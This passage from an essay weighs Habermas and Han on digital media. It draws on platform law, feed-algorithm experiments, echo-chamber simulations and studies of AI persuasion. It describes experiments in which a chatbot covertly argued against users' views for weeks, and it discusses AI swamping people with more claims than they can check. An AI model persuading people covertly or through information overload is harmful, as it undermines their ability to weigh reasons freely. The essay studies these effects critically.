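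Han also believes that the age of truth is over, whereas Habermas hopes that the breakdown he saw in the United States is temporary. Habermas compares digital media with printing, which made everyone a potential reader, and asks, "But how long did it take until everyone was able to read?" He thinks people can learn to be authors too, which partly means noticing how much they don't know. The comparison suggests that they may learn eventually but not soon, since mass literacy came centuries after Gutenberg and needed schools. Habermas does not say who would teach authorship. There is also less pressure to learn it than to learn to read, because people who can't read know that they can't, whereas people who post nonsense may receive many likes for it.

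### Whether the older public sphere was better

Several critics think Habermas views the media that platforms are replacing too favorably. Susen objects that he stresses how newspapers and broadcasters enlighten citizens but neglects how they manipulate them. He also thinks Habermas underrates the serious argument that takes place online, such as in long podcasts and live debates, and how social media helps people who face discrimination find one another. Jackson (2024), in *A New Transformation of the Public Sphere?*, goes further and argues that the open journalism whose loss Habermas regrets never existed. Established media excluded many people, who had to create their own media long before the internet. Jackson links some of today's reactionary anger to groups that present themselves as victims of a public sphere that has become too inclusive.

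Habermas's best defence is the difference between a counterpublic and a semi-public sphere. He argues that movements which form counterpublics still believe in a common public and want to broaden its perspective. Feminists, for example, criticised newspapers for ignoring women because they thought newspapers should address everyone. Members of a semi-public sphere have given up on that common audience. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that most people used to see the public sphere as inclusive, and those whom newspapers ignored had little reason to. Habermas cites no survey of how citizens saw it in 1965 or 1995, so he can't establish that their perception has changed.

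### Platform liability and EU law

Han puts his hope in people who listen and people with the courage to tell the truth, though he doubts that anyone can still hear the truth-tellers. Habermas turns to the law. The press and broadcasters have to correct false reports, and he wants platforms to be liable for the news they distribute even though they neither produce nor edit it. He considers competition law the wrong tool. Breaking up a large platform would not oblige the smaller ones that replaced it to check anything. He calls maintaining an inclusive media structure "a constitutional imperative".

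Habermas goes too far in describing platforms as companies that do not select content. Susen points out that platforms filter information by hand and by algorithm, and that they ban users and sometimes readmit them, as they did with Trump. But this objection helps Habermas's case for holding platforms liable, since a company that already decides what people see has less excuse for refusing responsibility.

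Pooley and Jansen (2024), in *Habermas Between Facts and Norms*, admire Habermas's refusal to give up on deliberation but find his remedies meagre and his faith in journalistic gatekeeping nostalgic. They doubt that his model can work without a fundamental change in how societies fund their media. This is a serious gap, because making platforms liable would not fund journalism. Patberg also thinks the essay leaves readers at a loss about what to do next. He suggests working out what social media should contribute to democracy before deciding how to redesign them, and he finds it strange that Habermas, who has written so much about democracy beyond the nation-state, does not connect that work to social media. Patberg partly defends Habermas by observing that he has always left the content of laws to democratic procedures. Still, liability is a concrete proposal, and Habermas says very little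 about how it would work.

Foster asks in the Oxford Political Review who would decide what is true. People disagree about whether the events of 6 January 2021 were an assault on democracy or a protest, and he fears that a state that ruled on such questions would increase the distrust it was trying to reduce. A duty to correct plain errors of fact would avoid part of this problem. A court could establish how many pedestrians drivers injured on Mill Lane, but it could hardly rule on whether the council despises small shops. Foster adds that liability would not reunite people who have withdrawn into echo chambers.

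The EU has met Habermas's demand only in part. The European Commission proposed the EU's main law on the subject, the Digital Services Act, in December 2020, eight months before the essay appeared. The Act has applied in full since February 2024. Under it, a platform is not liable for a user's illegal content if it does not know about the content and acts quickly once it does. Governments may not impose a general duty to monitor what users post. A false but lawful statement, such as a rumour of thirty deaths on Mill Lane, usually creates no liability for the platform, so in this respect the Act preserves the special position that Habermas wanted to end.

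Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services pose to civic discourse and elections, among other things, and take steps to reduce them. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. These duties largely concern the design of the service, so regulators can enforce them without ruling on the truth of each post, which partly answers Foster's worry. In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million for misleading users with its blue verification badge, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. The Act entitles approved researchers to study such data from the largest platforms, which may in time provide some of the evidence Habermas lacked in 2021.

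## What experiments and platform studies show

Hardly any of the researchers who have gathered evidence on these questions set out to test Habermas or Han, so most links between their results and the two philosophers are inferences. The experiments usually measure which policies people favour or how much they dislike the other party, and seldom measure whether anybody answered an objection.

### Feeds with and without an algorithm

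During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results, published in 2023. The change altered the political content people saw and made them less active on the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

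This counts against Pariser's filter bubble, but the researchers had only taken the algorithm away from people who were already used to it. Gauthier and colleagues suspected that some of its effects might persist after it was switched off. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had used the chronological feed before the experiment, so Gauthier and colleagues could also measure the effect of switching the algorithm on.

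Among these 1,206 people, those who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, than those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed did not change their opinions. Neither switch affected how strongly people identified with a party or how much they disliked the opposing one.

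The asymmetry probably arises because the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts they continue to see after they turn the algorithm off. A rule that lets users choose a chronological feed may therefore come too late for many of them. But the people who had been using the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The results also come from one platform in one summer, about a year before its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump.

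The posts themselves don't look much like a filter bubble. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts in Democrats' algorithmic feeds, compared with 5.4% in their chronological feeds, so the algorithm showed Democrats a little more of the other side than the accounts they had chosen did. It also showed Republicans and independents slightly more conservative posts. Habermas would be more troubled by the smaller share of posts from news organisations, which fell from 27% in the chronological feed to 11% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose.

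Ranking can also change how people feel about their political opponents. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The researchers used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic principles, then moved those posts up or down in users' feeds. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts became about 2 points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more became about 2 points cooler, according to Northeastern Global News. The experiment was too short to show whether the effect lasts.

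The researchers ranked posts without removing any. A duty to rank posts this way would not require anyone to rule on what is true, and neither do the EU's rules on platform design. But someone would still have to decide which posts count as hostile to democracy.

### Echo chambers, measured and simulated

Researchers often disagree about echo chambers because they measure different things. *A systematic review of echo chamber research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 129 studies and found that results varied with the method, platform and country. In an earlier version covering 112 studies, Hartmann and colleagues reported that studies of who connects with whom on a platform tended to find echo chambers, while studies of everything people read and watch tended not to.

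Studies of people's online contacts and studies of what they read could both be right about the same person. A shopkeeper, for example, may follow only angry shopkeepers online, yet read the local newspaper and hear customers' opinions all day. This would fit Han's account of digital tribes, but neither kind of study would show whether he pays attention to what his customers tell him.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested whether echo chambers would form on a very simple platform. They created 500 simulated users, whose age, party, religion and interests came from a survey of American voters, and used a language model to choose each user's actions. Over 10,000 steps, the users could post about the news, repost and follow one another. The researchers measured the outcome with an index that subtracts the number of ties within parties from the number between them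 and divides by the total. It runs from −1, when people follow only their own side, to +1, when they follow only the other. The average was −0.84, meaning that about 92% of ties were between users of the same party.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that echo chambers can arise without a recommendation algorithm. But their basic platform had a simple one, which filled half of each user's timeline with popular posts by strangers. A variant that showed strangers' posts chronologically is better evidence, because users clustered by party just as much. Attention became much more equal in that variant, with the most-followed user averaging 56 followers instead of 203, but extreme users gained influence relative to moderate ones.

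The researchers also tried showing people more posts by their political opponents. As Han would have expected, this made little difference, because the simulated users still engaged mainly with their own side. Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning worked better, but it moved the index only to −0.74, which means that about 87 in 100 ties were still within the same party.

These users are simulated, however, and a language model trained on a great deal of text about American partisans may play a Republican or a Democrat as a stereotype. Larooij and Törnberg themselves warn of such bias. A second simulation was more encouraging for advocates of platform regulation. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which has a co-author at Meta, reports that 13,835 simulated users engaged more with verified news when it appeared near the top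 of their feeds. Ranking it higher worked better than adding more of it or having celebrities recommend it. But engagement means liking, reposting or commenting, none of which requires a user to consider an objection.

This evidence is fairly consistent with Han's doubts about the filter bubble. It is less consistent with his view that personalisation plays only a minimal role in dividing the public, because both experiments on X found that a platform's choices affected what people thought or felt. Gauthier and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook became less polarised. Some of the harm may therefore come from using a platform at all, whichever feed it shows.

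### Cambridge Analytica's boasts

Han also believes that data let campaigns steer voters without their being aware of it. He relies partly on the boasts of Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. The company obtained Facebook data through an app on which about 300,000 people took a personality quiz. The app also collected data on their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people in all. The company matched some of these data with voter files and commercial records, predicted people's personalities and political leanings, and sorted them into groups for advertising.

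The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020) investigated Cambridge Analytica for three years and seized 31 servers and 700 terabytes of material. In its final letter to Parliament, it concluded that the company had probably exaggerated when it advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO found one data set with about 3,000 points on each of 100 million people, but others had far fewer, and the personality profiles covered 30 million people with ten points each. The largest figures on the ICO's incomplete list add up to roughly 4,100 points per person, for at most 30 million people.

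The company mostly used free, widely available tools for prediction, and its models were probably much less accurate for people whose data hadn't been used to train them. In internal messages, some employees doubted the accuracy of the predictions and worried about what their bosses were telling the public. The ICO also found that the company had played almost no part in the Brexit referendum. The company had analysed some membership data from the UK Independence Party, but the Facebook data it bought was about American voters.

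The ICO investigated the use of personal data and did not measure anyone's vote, so its findings do not show that the advertising failed. It could not establish which Facebook data the company had used in which campaign. Han's objection to privately targeted promises also still holds, since a crude profile is enough to make them. But the findings do undermine the claim that the company knew voters well enough to control them, which came mainly from its own marketing department.

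### Hidden and open persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert influence directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

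Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. This is evidence against the idea that influence works best when people don't notice it. But the experiment covered only one policy, and because the covert chatbot had to wait for users to raise the subject, the results can't show what a company could achieve by raising it first or by choosing what people see. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, according to one of the researchers, participants basically could not notice the reranking, and their feelings still shifted a little.

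Concealment does help a persuader in another way. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy issues in which some participants first saw a card saying that the chatbot would try to persuade them and reproducing its instructions word for word. The chatbot then persuaded them less on all 60 issues, by an estimated 2 points or more, while a label alone had only a small effect. The researchers had picked issues on which chatbots had proved persuasive before, so the size of the effect may differ on other subjects. The result fits Habermas's account of sincerity. Tom listened to Ruth differently once he remembered that she owned a café, and these participants seem to have done the same once they knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

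Han's fear of psychological targeting assumes that messages work much better when they fit the recipient. In *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI*, Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared AI messages tailored to individuals with a generic message and with conversations. All of them changed attitudes, but the researchers found no evidence that tailoring or conversation worked much better than the generic message. A campaign with a good argument may therefore gain little from tailoring it to each reader, at least in the ways these researchers tested.

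Another experiment gave a chatbot voters' written explanations of whom they preferred in the 2024 US election, then had the voters talk to it for about six minutes. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* reports that Trump supporters who talked to a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved almost 4 points towards her, while Harris supporters who talked to one arguing for Trump moved more than 2 points towards him. Because the chatbot could respond to the reasons voters gave, this is closer to argument than to using a secret personality profile, although the experiment does not show how much the explanations contributed.

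Open persuasion brings a different danger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that, across nearly 20,000 conversations, the models moved people's views about 5 points further than the experts did. They did this mainly by supplying more information. Ruth's neighbours could check one number against the police record, but they could hardly check forty during a conversation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. When people are given enough claims at once, they may not have time to inspect the reasons, even if they are free to.

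Tadepalli finds no evidence that AI has had comparable effects outside experiments. A plausible explanation, from Velez and colleagues, is that a chatbot can't force anybody into a political argument. Researchers pay participants to stay in the conversation, but voters can leave whenever they want.

### Listening, and the Habermas Machine

These experiments also bear on Han's claim that people have become unable to listen. Many participants changed their minds after hearing opposing arguments, so they cannot have ignored every contrary reason. But they did so in private, with a machine. Tom could concede a point to a chatbot without losing his place among the angry shopkeepers, whereas Han expects people to stop listening in front of their group. The results from Argyle and colleagues also call for caution, because their messages made some people's attitudes more moderate but had weaker and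 less consistent effects on people's willingness to treat political opponents as fellow participants in democracy.

Tessler and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of people considering one another's opinions, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built an AI system that drafts statements on behalf of a group and tested it with 5,734 participants in Britain. They called it the Habermas Machine because Habermas's theory of communicative action inspired it.

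If Ruth, Tom, Leila and two neighbours used the system, each would first write a private opinion on whether the council should close Mill Lane. A language model would turn the five opinions into several draft statements. A second model would predict how each resident would rank the drafts, and the system would present the one with the best predicted support across the group. The residents would then criticise it in writing. Leila might object that the statement leaves out the traffic past her door, and the system would use everyone's criticisms to write a new version for the group to judge. To train the system, Tessler and colleagues collected several rounds of people's responses and rewarded the language model for statements that groups approved of.

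Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Their opinions often moved closer together afterwards. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions, without a mediator, remained as divided as before. The machine's revised statements gave prominent space to dissenting views instead of reflecting only the majority's.

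These results suggest that people can still take account of what others think, at least when it is presented to them clearly. They are weaker evidence on whether a machine mediates better than a skilled person, because the human mediators were ordinary participants assigned to the role. Tessler and colleagues warn that the method depends on users who represent the wider population and contribute in good faith, and Han's tribes would presumably not meet the second condition.

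Later critics have mostly accepted the statistical results but questioned the machine's purpose. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post in Communications of the ACM, calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. Participants in the experiments wrote to the machine and never spoke to one another. They resemble Rousseau's silent citizens, but they gave reasons, read a text that incorporated other people's reasons, and could object to it.

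The machine also looks for the statement that the group will approve of most, but Habermas never judged a debate by approval. Nor does it check facts. If all five residents believed that drivers had injured thirty people on Mill Lane, they might endorse a statement that said so without anyone checking the police record. Predicting approval is what Han means by digital rationality, even if the data here are arguments.

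A similar problem arises when researchers use deliberation to judge AI. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with language models. They propose judging a model's influence by comparing it with deliberative opinion polls, in which citizens discuss an issue before pollsters ask for their views. This is a sensible way to detect a model that pushes people in an odd direction. But for Habermas, the result of deliberation is legitimate because participants have to answer one another, and a person talking to a model can reach the same opinion without having to answer anybody.

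Whether the Habermas Machine supports discourse or replaces it therefore depends on how people use its statements. The council could hand residents the draft at the start of the meeting on Mill Lane, and Leila would arrive knowing that her neighbours had at least read her objection. If the council instead adopted the draft and cancelled the meeting, most residents would like the text, but none would have had to defend it.
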